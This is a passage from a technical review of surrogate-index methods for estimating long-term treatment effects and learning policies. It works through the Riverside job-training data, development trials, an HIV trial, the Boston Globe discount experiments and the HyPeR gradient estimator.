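Athey and colleagues also tried two other estimators. One weights historical outcomes more heavily when people with similar surrogates were more often in Riverside's treatment group. The other combines weights and predictions and is doubly robust. With six quarters of data, the estimates are 6.3 and 6.5 points, respectively. They prove that with enough data and correctly fitted models, all three estimators approach the same number, even if that number is wrong. The agreement is therefore reassuring about the fitted models but isn't evidence for surrogacy or comparability.

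### Why the data cannot contradict the assumptions

Athey and colleagues also prove that unconfoundedness, surrogacy and comparability jointly have no testable implications in this two-dataset layout, meaning that any two datasets would be consistent with all three.

An analyst can't test surrogacy or comparability from the recorded columns, however many rows there are, because the same data could come from a world in which both assumptions hold. In one such world, each person in the experiment has a target reward copied from a randomly chosen historical person with the same surrogates and context. Surrogacy holds because the copying ignores the action, and comparability holds because the copied rewards follow the historical distribution. The analyst can check only the overlap requirement, by looking for people in the experiment who resemble nobody in the historical data.

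The made-up drug from the previous section gives a concrete case. It suppresses arrhythmia in 80% of patients instead of 20%, but its toxicity adds 4 points to everyone's risk of death. Suppose the new trial has two equal arms, and that half of the patients in the historical data also took the drug, though nobody recorded which half. In the historical data, 5.2% of suppressed patients died and 5.8% of the others. If those rates apply regardless of treatment, the drug changes the death rate by

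$$(0.8-0.2)\cdot(5.2-5.8)=-0.36\ \text{points}$$

The toxic drug appears to save a few lives but actually raises the death rate by 2.2 points. A harmless drug would produce exactly the same two datasets.

An analyst can test surrogacy once a single dataset records action, surrogate and target together. The test compares target outcomes for treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value, as in the earlier check of Prentice's criterion. When such data exist, the index is useful mainly for making estimates more precise, or for evaluating the next drug if it works in the same way.

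Athey and colleagues suggest a partial check that can be run earlier, using held-out intermediate outcomes. After three years, for example, an analyst could test whether six quarters of data would have predicted the programme's effect on employment through the twelfth quarter. Failure would be a clear warning, although an index that passes could still be wrong about year nine.

*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) describes direct effects, which bypass the surrogate, as common in practice. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that surrogacy also fails if the surrogates and the target share a hidden cause, like the scarred hearts in the previous section, so recording every channel would not be enough. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) offers a method for such hidden causes, but it still assumes that there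 is no direct effect.

### How large the bias can be

Although the data can't reveal whether surrogacy fails, Athey and colleagues give a formula for the resulting error. Let $e(s,x)$ be the share of treated people among those in the experiment with surrogates $s$ and context $x$, and $e(x)$ the share among everyone with context $x$. Let $m_0$ be the untreated counterpart of $m_1$. If comparability holds but surrogacy may not, then

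$$\text{true effect}-\text{index estimate}=\mathbb{E}\left[\big(m_1(s,x)-m_0(s,x)\big)\,\frac{e(s,x)\,(1-e(s,x))}{e(x)\,(1-e(x))}\right]$$

The first factor is the difference that treatment still makes among people with the same surrogates. For the drug, it is 4 points throughout. The fraction can be computed from the experiment alone. Half of all patients took the drug, including 80% of suppressed patients and 20% of the others, so the fraction is $0.8\cdot0.2/(0.5\cdot0.5)=0.64$ in both groups. The error is $0.64\cdot4=2.56$ points, which is the distance from $-0.36$ to $+2.2$.

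The error is smaller than 4 points because some of the toxicity shows up in the historical death rates. Most suppressed patients had taken the drug, which makes suppression look less beneficial than it is. This works only if the historical data include the drug in the same proportion as the trial. For a new drug they would include only untreated patients, and comparability would fail as well. Athey and colleagues have a second formula for that, which applies on its own when surrogacy holds:

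$$\text{true effect}-\text{index estimate}=\mathbb{E}\left[\big(m_N(s,x)-m_H(s,x)\big)\,\frac{e(s,x)-e(x)}{e(x)\,(1-e(x))}\right]$$

When both assumptions fail, the two errors add up. Among untreated patients, 2% of the suppressed and 5% of the others die, so an index trained only on these patients estimates an effect of $0.6\cdot(2-5)=-1.8$ points and leaves out the whole direct effect. The total error is 4 points, with 1.44 from the failure of comparability and 2.56 from the failure of surrogacy.

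The second fraction averages zero within each context, so if everyone in the new experiment does worse than their historical counterparts by the same amount, the error cancels when the analyst subtracts one group from the other. A failure of comparability biases the estimated effect only when the mismatch varies with the surrogates and the treatment changes those surrogates.

The analyst doesn't know the size of the direct effect, but may be willing to put a limit on it. If it is at most $c$ in either direction, the true effect differs from the index estimate by at most $c$ times the average fraction. With a limit of 4 points, the drug's effect is between $-2.92$ and $+2.20$ points, and the true value is at one end of that range. For the comparability assumption, the corresponding multiplier is the average absolute value of the second fraction, which is 1.2 for the drug.

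Without any limit, the range depends on what values the outcome can take. Death is yes or no, so at the extremes, all the deaths occurred among treated patients or all among untreated ones. Since 5.5% of patients died overall and the arms are the same size, the effect could be anything from $-11$ to $+11$ percentage points. If surrogacy holds but comparability may fail, the range is $-60$ to $+60$ points, because the drug changes suppression in a net 60% of patients, and it might be that all suppressed patients survive and all others die, or the reverse.

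If the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the two datasets are consistent with an effect of any size. Suppose the target were the patients' wealth, and consider the suppressed patients, 80% of whom took the drug. Raising the average wealth of the treated by \$1 and lowering that of the untreated by \$4 leaves the overall average unchanged but increases the difference between treated and untreated by \$5. This change can be repeated indefinitely without contradicting either dataset.

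### What the hidden Riverside records showed

Since Athey and colleagues had the full records, they could also test the assumptions directly. To test surrogacy, they used the Riverside data to estimate the programme's effect on long-term employment among people with the same context and early outcomes. To test comparability, they pooled all four counties and estimated how much people in Riverside differed from similar people elsewhere. Both quantities should be zero if the assumptions hold.

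| Quarters of surrogates | Programme effect left over | t-statistic | Riverside difference | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 points | 5.4 | 0.8 points | 1.7 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 3.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.0 | −0.7 | −1.8 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −1.1 | −3.0 |
| 12 | −0.4 | −0.7 | −1.5 | −5.0 |
| 24 | −0.5 | −1.8 | −0.5 | −3.6 |

Surrogacy clearly fails with one or two quarters of data, and the leftover effect accounts for nearly all of the index's error. With one quarter, the index gives 1.1 points and the leftover effect is 5.2, for a total of 6.3, compared with a measured effect of 6.4. The total is 6.7 with two quarters and 6.5 with six. By six quarters the test no longer detects a violation, although with a standard error of 0.8 points it could easily miss a small one.

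Comparability holds less well as the surrogates improve. At six and twelve quarters, the Riverside difference is several standard errors from zero. The manuscript calls this a violation of surrogacy rather than comparability, which must be a slip. People in Riverside worked less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early record. The local economy may explain this, or perhaps the jobs people took under the any-job policy didn't last.

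The six-quarter index was nevertheless close to the truth, perhaps because a difference between Riverside and the other counties that is the same for everyone cancels out of the effect in the comparability formula. This test measures only the average difference between them, so it can flag a harmless mismatch. It can also miss a harmful one if people with good early records do better than expected and people with poor ones do worse.

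Using six quarters of data, Athey and colleagues bound the programme's effect on employment between −18.6 and +12.4 points if they drop surrogacy, and between −7.6 and +19.4 if they drop comparability instead. Both ranges include zero, so almost everything the index adds comes from the assumptions. But these bounds are worst cases. The fraction in the surrogacy formula never averages more than 1, so if comparability holds, a direct effect would have to lower employment by more than 6 points to turn the six-quarter estimate of 6.1 negative, and it is hard to see why job training would do that.

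Athey and colleagues propose a public library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term effects in past experiments, so that researchers don't have to assume surrogacy without evidence for each new programme. If six quarters of employment data worked for many job programmes, they would probably work for the next. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) explains that even an index with no error in one trial may fail in another, so researchers should look at the spread of errors across many trials. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) learns the relation between early and late outcomes from the averages of past experiments, without individual records. This relaxes both assumptions, but it requires at least as many experiments as there are early measurements, and usually far more.

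### Nine development trials

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested the index more broadly on nine randomised trials from developing countries, with follow-ups of 5 to 20 years. The treatments included cash grants in Sri Lanka and Uganda, deworming pills in Kenya and psychotherapy in Pakistan. In each trial they measured the long-term effect, hid the long-term outcomes, trained an index on the control group and used it to estimate the effect again.

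On average, the index underestimated the effect of job training. Across five prediction methods, each tested with and without the participants' background characteristics, the average error ranged from −0.05 to −0.07 standard deviations of the outcome. The average true effect was 0.105, so the index's average estimate was roughly half the true effect. Individual estimates also varied a lot around their average. Even for the best version, the typical error (the root mean square) was 0.10, about as large as the average effect.

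Bernard and colleagues give two explanations, one of which is missing surrogates. If deworming raises adult income through both schooling and social skills, but the survey measured only schooling, the index leaves out part of the benefit. Training on the control group makes this worse because, as with the drug, the historical data contain no information about the direct effect.

Their other explanation is that the predictions were much closer to the average than the real outcomes were. This is less convincing, because the same is true of any good prediction. Suppose 50% of people with a school certificate later find work, and 40% of people without one do. The correct predictions are 0.5 and 0.4, while every outcome is 0 or 1. If a programme gives everyone a certificate and has no other effect, the index still gets the average gain exactly right. Predictions close to the average are a problem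 only if the method pulls them closer than the data warrant, as some machine-learning methods do.

Using more surrogates helped only slightly. The single best surrogate had an average error of −0.059, and a regression on all of them had an average error of −0.049. The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from 0.02 to 0.92, but indices with higher correlations did not clearly have smaller errors in the estimated effect. Accurate predictions on historical data are therefore poor evidence that a surrogate index will estimate a treatment effect well. For example, family wealth may predict very well who goes to university, but it doesn't help evaluate a programme that leaves family wealth unchanged.

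Treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on a positive effect, as Bernard and colleagues suggest, is risky. In their own results, the average error is −0.05 with a spread of 0.09, so more than a quarter of the estimates would be too high if the errors were roughly normal. The index should also overestimate in some settings. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) considers historical data in which people received further investments later on. The model attributes the gains from those investments to the early outcomes, so it exaggerates what a new treatment will achieve by itself.

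The trials may also make the method look better than it is. Researchers usually pay for a long follow-up when the early results were good and seem likely to last, and early data are unusually informative in such cases.

### Estimates when surrogacy is in doubt

In the nine trials, the index gave clearly more precise estimates than the real long-term outcomes, with standard errors that were on average 52% as large. A person's income in 20 years depends on many things unrelated to the treatment, and the prediction leaves most of them out. For Riverside, Athey and colleagues calculate that knowing surrogacy holds would cut the standard error to a third. This precision makes the index attractive even to researchers who have the target outcome. Researchers have recently looked for ways to gain some of it without relying completely on surrogacy.

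If no dataset contains both the action and the target, researchers can at least calculate how the answer changes as surrogacy fails. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) does this with a copula, a function that describes how strongly treatment and outcome go together among people with the same surrogates and context. The method gives a single estimate for a given copula and a range without one. They apply it to an anti-poverty programme in Pakistan. *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2026) estimates separate effects for different kinds of people, and computes a range for each from a limit on the direct effect. The analyst has to supply the copula or the limit from outside the data.

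Researchers can do more when the treatment, surrogate and target are all recorded for some people. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a trial with 2,139 HIV patients that compared the drug zidovudine alone with three other treatments. The target was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, after 96 weeks, which was missing for 37% of patients. The surrogate was the same count after 20 weeks, which was recorded for everyone.

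| | Estimated gain in CD4 cells | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Without the 20-week count | 62.0 | 9.6 |
| With the 20-week count, not assuming surrogacy | 62.1 | 9.2 |
| Assuming surrogacy | 31.5 | 3.9 |

Assuming surrogacy cuts the standard error by more than half, but it also halves the estimated benefit. Surrogacy fails here even though the surrogate is an early measurement of the same quantity. Among patients with the same 20-week count, those on the newer treatments had about 37 more cells at 96 weeks. Liu and colleagues used their estimates in a version of the surrogacy-bias formula adapted to missing outcomes, and predicted that assuming surrogacy would lower the estimated benefit by 31.2 cells. The actual difference was 30.6.

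Their method, SACES, mixes the estimate that assumes surrogacy with the safe estimate, which doesn't. For each possible mixture, it estimates the squared bias from the distance to the safe estimate, subtracts the part of that distance that noise would explain, and adds the variance. It then picks the mixture with the lowest total. In the HIV trial, the squared distance between the two estimates is about 936, while the variance of the safe estimate is only 85, so the method gives the estimate that assumes surrogacy a weight of just 8% and estimates a gain of 59.6 cells.

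SACES works best when the surrogacy assumption nearly holds or is badly violated. In simulations with 1,000 people and moderate violations, it sometimes kept too much of the biased estimate, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the truth less than 95% of the time. The problem disappeared with 20,000 people, but a researcher with that many target outcomes needs a surrogate much less.

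## Subscriber discounts at The Boston Globe

The job training studies estimated the average effect of a programme, but a newspaper that offers discounts to keep its subscribers has to choose who gets one. A discount may persuade some people who were about to cancel to stay, while people who would have stayed anyway just pay less. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, used a surrogate index to make this choice for digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe*, whose parent company partly funded the work.

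In August 2018 the newspaper emailed some subscribers that their price would fall from \$6.93 to \$4.99 a week for eight weeks. The discount cost the newspaper \$15.52 for each subscriber who would have stayed anyway, or a little over two weeks of full-price subscription. It therefore pays off only if it extends subscriptions by more than that on average. The target reward was revenue over three years, but the newspaper wanted to plan its next round of offers well before three years had passed.

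### From six months of data to a policy

The surrogates were revenue and the number of articles read in each of 20 sections of the website, both measured over the first six months. Yang and colleagues used records from 2015 to 2018 to fit a model that predicts three-year revenue from these surrogates and the subscriber's characteristics. They used its predictions, called the surrogate index, to fill in the missing revenue for everyone in the experiment.

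They had no earlier discount experiment to learn from, so they gave the discount more often to people whom another model rated as likely to cancel. They reasoned that a discount can't lower a 10% risk of cancelling by more than 10 points. But everyone had some chance of getting the discount, and nobody's chance was above 50%, so they could use the log to evaluate other policies. Of about 45,000 subscribers, 806 received the discount.

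The next step gives every subscriber a score for each action. Write $\tilde r_i$ for subscriber $i$'s imputed revenue, and $\hat q(x,a)$ for a second model, fitted to the experiment, that predicts imputed revenue from context and action. The score is the doubly robust estimator applied to one person and one action:

$$\hat\gamma_a(x_i)=\hat q(x_i,a)+\frac{\mathbb{1}\{a_i=a\}}{\pi_0(a\mid x_i)}\,\big(\tilde r_i-\hat q(x_i,a)\big)$$

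Suppose a subscriber had a 2% chance of a discount and got one. The second model predicts \$720 with the discount, but the imputed revenue is \$800. The score for the discount is then $720+80/0.02=4{,}720$ dollars, which is far too high for one person. But 49 out of 50 such people don't get the discount and keep a score of \$720, so the average over all 50 is \$800.

The doubly robust correction fixes errors in $\hat q$, but it can't fix errors in the surrogate index, because $\tilde r_i$ comes from that index.

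The learned policy is the one with the highest total score:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\frac1n\sum_i\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat\gamma_a(x_i)$$

Yang and colleagues treat this as a classification problem. The correct label for each subscriber is the action with the highest score, and the penalty for a wrong label is the difference in scores. An ordinary classifier can then learn the policy from the subscribers' characteristics.

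Finally, the newspaper deploys the policy with some randomness, so that the next round also produces useful data. The analyst resamples the experiment's data many times and learns a policy from each resample. If 30% of these policies would give a given subscriber a discount, that subscriber gets one with probability 30%. This method, called bootstrap Thompson sampling, experiments most on subscribers for whom the data least clearly show whether to offer a discount.

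### Right choices from wrong effect sizes

If surrogacy and comparability hold, every policy has the same value on the index as on real revenue, so the best policy is also the same. But Yang and colleagues point out that a weaker condition is enough to find the best policy. Let $\tau(x)$ be the true effect of the discount on the revenue of subscribers with context $x$, and $\tilde\tau(x)$ its effect on the surrogate index. The best policy gives a discount wherever $\tau(x)$ is positive, whatever its size, so the index leads to the best policy if $\tilde\tau(x)$ has the same sign as $\tau(x)$ in every context. With more than two actions, this condition, called sign preservation, has to hold for every pair, and then the best action on the index is also the best for real revenue.

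An index that exaggerated every effect tenfold would pass this test, as would the surrogate in the example of robust and fragile patients, where suppressing the arrhythmia indicated the right treatment within each group. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) argues more generally that good decisions don't require accurate effect estimates.

When the signs differ, the loss depends on the true effect for the people affected. For a choice between two actions, the regret, meaning the value lost compared with the best policy, is

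$$\text{regret}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,|\tau(x)|\cdot\mathbb{1}\{\tilde\tau(x)\text{ and }\tau(x)\text{ have different signs}\}\Big]$$

Here is a made-up newspaper whose index overstates the effect of a discount by \$3 for everyone:

| | Share of subscribers | True effect | Effect on the index | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to cancel | 20% | +\$60 | +\$63 | Discount (right) |
| Loyal | 50% | −\$15 | −\$12 | None (right) |
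| Undecided | 30% | −\$2 | +\$1 | Discount (wrong) |

The bias changes the choice only for undecided subscribers, whose true effect is close to zero. The regret is $0.3\cdot2=0.60$ dollars per subscriber, so the policy gains \$11.40 instead of the best policy's \$12. A bias can change a choice only if it is larger than the true effect, so a \$3 bias never costs more than \$3 per person.

If the analyst knows only that the bias is at most $b$, the regret is at most the average of $b-|\tilde\tau(x)|$, counting negative values as zero. For the made-up newspaper, this bound is also \$0.60. A useful $b$ is hard to find. Yang and colleagues adapt a formula from Athey and colleagues for the case where surrogacy fails, based on how much of the variation in revenue and in treatment the surrogates explain. The bound it gives is very loose when few people are treated. If 2% get the discount, and the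 surrogates explain three quarters of the variation in revenue but none of the variation in who got the discount, then $b$ is about 3.6 standard deviations of revenue.

The index is less reliable for estimating the policy's value. For the made-up newspaper, it gives a gain of $0.2\cdot63+0.3\cdot1=12.90$ dollars, but the true gain is \$11.40.

Effect sizes also matter if the newspaper can't choose separately for each kind of subscriber. Suppose it can't tell apart two groups of equal size, with true effects of +\$10 and −\$6. Giving everyone a discount would gain an average of \$2 per person. If the effects on the index are +\$2 and −\$6, both signs are right, but the average is −\$2, so the newspaper gives nobody a discount. Effect sizes would also matter under a limited budget, because the newspaper would have to rank subscribers by the size of the effect, but the *Globe* had no such limit.

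Sign preservation is as hard to check without target rewards as surrogacy. It is most plausible when a treatment clearly works for some people and clearly fails for others. Yang and colleagues weren't sure discounts were like this, so they wanted to compare the results with real revenue.

### Two experiments

The policy learned from the first experiment would give a discount to 21% of subscribers. Yang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the subscribers and used the index to estimate the policy's value on them. The estimated gain over treating no one was \$40 per subscriber over three years (95% interval \$10 to \$75), or \$1.7 million in total.

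The policy gives discounts more often to newer subscribers and to those who read a moderate amount of sports coverage. People at the highest risk of cancelling also get discounts more often, but some people at very low risk get them even more often. Risk alone is a poor guide to who will respond to a discount. The *Globe* told the researchers that over a quarter of its lost subscribers left because a credit card had expired, which a discount presumably does little to prevent.

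The second experiment began in July 2019 with about 95,000 subscribers. The randomised version of the first policy selected 5,688 of them, and each received one of six offers at random: a thank-you email, a \$20 gift card, or one of four discounts. Only one of the discounts had been offered in the first experiment. This time people had to click a button within 24 hours to claim their benefit.

The two smallest discounts, which cut the price to \$5.99 a week for four or eight weeks, reduced cancellations the most. The policy learned from this experiment gives about a quarter of subscribers each of four options: nothing, the email alone, the four-week discount, and the eight-week discount. Almost nobody gets a gift card or a larger discount. According to the index, this policy gains \$30 per subscriber over three years (95% interval \$12 to \$50), or \$2.8 million in total.

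Yang and colleagues did not pool the two experiments because the effect of the discount used in both looked different in some months. The subscribers were similar, so the researchers attribute the difference to a change in how people respond. The new claim button may be a simpler explanation.

### The check against real revenue

By February 2020, the newspaper had 18 months of actual revenue data for the first experiment. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with 18-month revenue as the target and evaluated each policy on held-out subscribers' actual revenue.

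| Policy learned from | Compared with | Result in real revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate index, 1 month of data | Treating no one | No detectable gain |
| Surrogate index, 2 to 6 months of data | Treating no one | Significant gain |
| Short-term revenue alone, 1 to 6 months | Treating no one | No detectable gain |
| Surrogate index, 6 months of data | Policy learned from real 18-month revenue | \$8 less per subscriber (95% interval from \$24 less to \$5 more) |

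The significant gains are the best evidence for the method, because they don't rely on the index being right. They also required good targeting, since the discount's average effect on revenue across everyone who received it in the experiment was still mostly negative after 18 months.

One month of data was too little because the discount lasted eight weeks. After a month, no subscriber had seen the price go back up, so the surrogates couldn't show who would cancel when it did. Another product would need a different minimum, but the surrogates should at least cover the end of the treatment.

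Short-term revenue has a different problem because it includes the full cost of the discount but only a few months of the benefit. Suppose a discount persuades someone to stay for two years instead of cancelling in month five. Six-month revenue includes about one extra month of payments, while the index can include the payments that usually follow from a subscriber who is still active. Short-term revenue isn't always a bad target, though. Yang and colleagues cite a study of free trials in which a policy trained on short-term outcomes also did well in the long term.

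They conclude that the index outperforms short-term revenue, but this is less certain than it sounds because they compared each kind of policy with treating no one, not with the other kind. One policy's gain can be statistically significant and another's not, even when the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

The comparison with the policy learned from real revenue is also weak evidence that the two policies are equally good. The interval makes a loss of more than \$24 per subscriber unlikely, but a loss of \$24 each would still total about \$1 million across 45,000 subscribers. The held-out fifth would contain only about 160 people who received the discount. More than 80% of subscribers had less than a 2% chance of getting it, so anyone in that group who got it carries a weight of over 50. Before the experiment, Yang and colleagues suspected it would be too small to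 distinguish between targeting policies.

The two policies chose the same action for 72% of subscribers, which Yang and colleagues call encouraging. However, two policies that each gave discounts to a random 21% of subscribers would agree for 67% of them ($0.21^2+0.79^2$). If the 18-month policies gave discounts to about as many subscribers as the three-year policy does, 72% is barely better than chance.

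Agreement between the policies also makes the comparison less precise. As Lee and Kosorok explain, a subscriber's outcome can't help distinguish two policies that choose the same action for that subscriber. All of the \$8 difference comes from the 28% of subscribers for whom the policies choose different actions. Among them, the difference is about \$29 per person, with an interval from \$86 less to \$18 more.

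The policy learned from real revenue may not be a high standard either. *Doing More with Less*, a study of targeting with short-term signals, finds that policies learned from long-term outcomes can fail to improve long-term results, particularly when the outcome is the sum of many repeated customer actions. Both *Globe* policies had only 806 discounts to learn from, so they may be well short of the best one.

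### The projected \$4–5 million

The study's best-known result, a \$4–5 million increase in revenue over three years, is a projection, although the abstract reports it in the past tense. It is the sum of the gains estimated using the index for the two learned policies, \$1.7 million and \$2.8 million. The newspaper didn't apply either policy in full to the subscribers these estimates cover. Under the second policy, for example, 77% of them would receive an offer, but only 6% received one in the experiment.

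Holding out a fifth of the subscribers protects the first estimate from overfitting, but not from errors in the index, which was used both to select the policy and to measure its value. As in Riverside, the confidence intervals do not account for these errors. Three-year revenue data for the first experiment existed by August 2021, but the February 2022 revision still checks only the first 18 months.

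A rough calculation suggests that the first estimate is too high. Only 21% of subscribers get a discount, so a gain of \$40 per subscriber is about \$190 per recipient. To produce that gain and cover the cost of the discount, each recipient would have to pay full price for about 30 extra weeks. About 80% of subscribers were still paying after 18 months. If people kept leaving at that rate, the average subscriber would miss about 30 of the 156 weeks in three years, so the discount would have to prevent nearly all cancellations. In the experiment, the discount reduced cancellations by about 28% among those who received it.

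The policy may select people who are more likely than average to cancel or who respond better to an offer, but it would have to do this very well. The lower end of the interval, \$10 per subscriber, requires about nine extra weeks and is more plausible. The second estimate is more modest, at about \$39 per person offered a discount. The method probably made better choices than treating no one, but the evidence for how much money it would bring in is much weaker.

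### A simulation in which surrogacy fails

The *Globe* data can't show how much a policy would lose if more of the discount's effect bypassed the surrogates. *Representation Learning for Sample-Efficient CATE Estimation by Leveraging Multiple Outcomes* (Swaroop, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulation, where the true effect on every person is known. Each simulated person had 1,000 recorded characteristics and ten surrogates. The researchers trained a neural network on 10,000 untreated people to compress the characteristics into ten numbers. They also fitted a model to predict the target from those numbers and the surrogates. They then used an experiment with 500 people to estimate whom the treatment would help most.

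The policy treats the 20% of people with the largest estimated effects. A score of 0 means it does no better than treating a random 20%, and a score of 1 means it finds exactly the right people. The direct effect varied from person to person, depending on traits that had no influence on the surrogates. The results are averages over ten simulated datasets:

| Strength of the direct effect | Share of the variation in effects that bypasses the surrogates | Policy score | Error in estimated effects |
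|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.936 | 0.423 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.665 | 0.767 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.425 | 0.911 |

The error is the typical mistake divided by the spread of the true effects, so estimating the same average effect for everyone would give an error of 1. At strength 2 the estimates are only slightly better than that, but the policy still captures over 40% of the possible gain. Inaccurate estimates can again lead to useful choices, although here they need to rank the effects correctly rather than get their signs right.

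A short calculation explains the scores. Let a person's effect be $m+\delta d$, where $m$ passes through the surrogates, $\delta d$ is the direct part, and $m$ and $d$ are unrelated and have the same spread. Ranking people by $m$ selects those with high $m$ but average $d$, so the gain is proportional to the spread of $m$. If the effects are roughly normally distributed, a perfect policy's gain is proportional to the spread of $m+\delta d$, which is $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ times as large. Dividing the starting score of 0.936 by this factor gives 0.66 for $\delta=1$ and 0.42 for $\delta=2$, almost exactly what Swaroop and colleagues found.

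The surrogates are only one cause of the decline. Another is that the network learned from untreated people, so its training did not favor keeping the traits that determine the direct effect. When Swaroop and colleagues replaced the predicted outcomes with real ones from the experiment, the error at strength 2 fell only from 0.911 to 0.898.

The decline is also gradual because the direct effect is unrelated to the surrogates. With clickbait, by contrast, the thumbnails that attract the most clicks may also disappoint the most people. If the direct effect opposed the surrogates strongly enough, the score would be negative, and choosing people at random would be better. The score also doesn't measure whether anyone should be treated at all, since the policy always treats 20% of people. If the treatment harmed everyone, a policy that picked the people it harmed least would still score 1.

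## Video recommendation with a few observed target rewards

The *Globe* learned its policy from predicted revenue alone, because nobody in the experiment had yet been observed for three years. Many other logs do record the target reward on a small share of rows. Takehi and colleagues designed HyPeR (Hybrid Policy Optimization for Partially-Observed Reward) for such logs. It uses secondary rewards on every row to reduce noise, and the few observed target rewards to remove the bias that the secondary rewards would otherwise cause. They tested it on simulated data and on viewing records from Kuaishou, a short-video platform.

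### Estimators that use one kind of reward

HyPeR's main competitors are two doubly robust estimators of the policy gradient. As before, $w_i$ is the importance weight, $g_i$ the gradient of the log-probability of the logged action, $o_i$ marks rows with a target reward, and $p_i$ is the observation probability. Write $\hat G_i$ for the gradient that a reward model predicts in context $x_i$:

$$\hat G_i=\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a)\,g(x_i,a)$$

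The estimator called r-DR uses only rows with a target reward:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\frac{o_i}{p_i}\Big\{\hat G_i+w_i\big(r_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)g_i\Big\}$$

Its counterpart, s-DR, uses every row but replaces the target with a surrogate $F(s_i)$. With $\hat F(x,a)$ for the predicted surrogate, it is

$$\frac1n\sum_i\Big\{\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid x_i)\,\hat F(x_i,a)\,g(x_i,a)+w_i\big(F(s_i)-\hat F(x_i,a_i)\big)g_i\Big\}$$

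As in the *Globe* study, the doubly robust correction can't repair a surrogate that favours the wrong action.

### The three-part gradient

HyPeR needs two models of the target reward. One, $\hat q(x,a)$, predicts it from context and action, and the other, $\hat q(x,a,s)$, also uses the secondary rewards. The gradient estimate is

$$\frac1n\sum_i\Big\{\hat G_i+w_i\big(\hat q(x_i,a_i,s_i)-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)g_i+\frac{o_i}{p_i}\,w_i\big(r_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i,s_i)\big)g_i\Big\}$$

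The first part predicts the target reward from the context and action. The second updates this prediction using the secondary rewards, and the third corrects the updated prediction wherever the target reward is observed.

This example uses rows with an importance weight of 1 and an observation probability of 0.2, and it omits the factor $g_i$. The first model predicts a reward of 0.12. Because the secondary reward looks good, the second model raises the prediction to 0.30, but the true reward is 0.05.

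| | Target observed (20% of rows) | Target missing (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from context and action | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Update from the secondary reward | +0.18 | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| Correction | −1.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Total | −0.95 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The correction on an observed row is $(0.05-0.30)/0.2=-1.25$. The second prediction cancels out of the average whatever its value, so the average equals 0.05, though no single row does.

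A bad update still makes the estimate noisier. The totals in the table have a standard deviation of 0.50. Without the update, the correction would start from 0.12, the totals would be −0.23 and 0.12, and their standard deviation would be 0.14.

Misalignment does not necessarily cause such bad updates. The analyst fits the second model to observed target rewards, so if users who click on a certain thumbnail tend to be disappointed, the model can learn to lower its prediction after a click. A surrogate that always moved opposite to the target would be as useful here as one that always moved with it. The bad updates come from fitting the model poorly, which is a risk when only a few hundred rows have a target.

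The cancellation also assumes that the model was not trained on the rows used for the correction. A model flexible enough to memorise the observed rewards would have zero error on each of them, so the correction would be zero and HyPeR would only fill in the missing rewards with predictions. Takehi and colleagues describe fitting the model on the whole log, but their proof treats the model as fixed.

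Kallus and Mao avoid this problem with cross-fitting: they split the data into parts and predict each part with models fitted on the others. Their 2020 paper uses the same three-part formula to estimate the average effect of a treatment instead of a policy gradient. They prove that, under their assumptions, no well-behaved estimator can be more precise than theirs in large samples. Takehi and colleagues do not cite this paper. Their contribution is to apply the formula to policy learning and add the mixing weight described below.

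### How much noise the secondary rewards remove

Takehi and colleagues prove that the variance of r-DR minus that of the three-part gradient, multiplied by $n$, is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1-p}{p}\,w^2g^2\Big\{\big(q(x,a,s)-\hat q(x,a)\big)^2-\big(q(x,a,s)-\hat q(x,a,s)\big)^2\Big\}\right]$$

where $q(x,a,s)$ is the true average reward given all three. The braces hold the squared error without the secondary rewards minus the squared error with them. If the secondary rewards improve the prediction, the variance falls. In the worked case they make it worse, and the difference is $4\cdot(0.07^2-0.25^2)=-0.23$.

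The fraction in front is 4 when 20% of the target rewards are visible and 99 when 1% are. It arises because chance determines which rows get a target. A prediction error of $e$ becomes a correction of $e/p$ on rows with a target and zero on the rest, and this correction has variance $e^2(1-p)/p$. When every target reward is visible, the fraction is zero, so the secondary rewards cannot help. Kallus and Mao found the same, and showed that secondary rewards also add nothing if they are recorded only on rows that have the target.

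However, the r-DR in the proof is not the r-DR of the main text. In the main text, $\hat G_i$ stands inside the braces, so the estimator drops the model's prediction on rows without a target. In the appendix it stands outside:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\Big\{\hat G_i+\frac{o_i}{p_i}\,w_i\big(r_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)g_i\Big\}$$

The theorem therefore compares HyPeR with a version of r-DR that already uses every row for the model term. Writing $G$ for the true gradient in a context and $\hat G$ for the model's, the main-text version has a variance (again times $n$) that is higher by

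$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1-p}{p}\,\hat G\,(2G-\hat G)\right]$$

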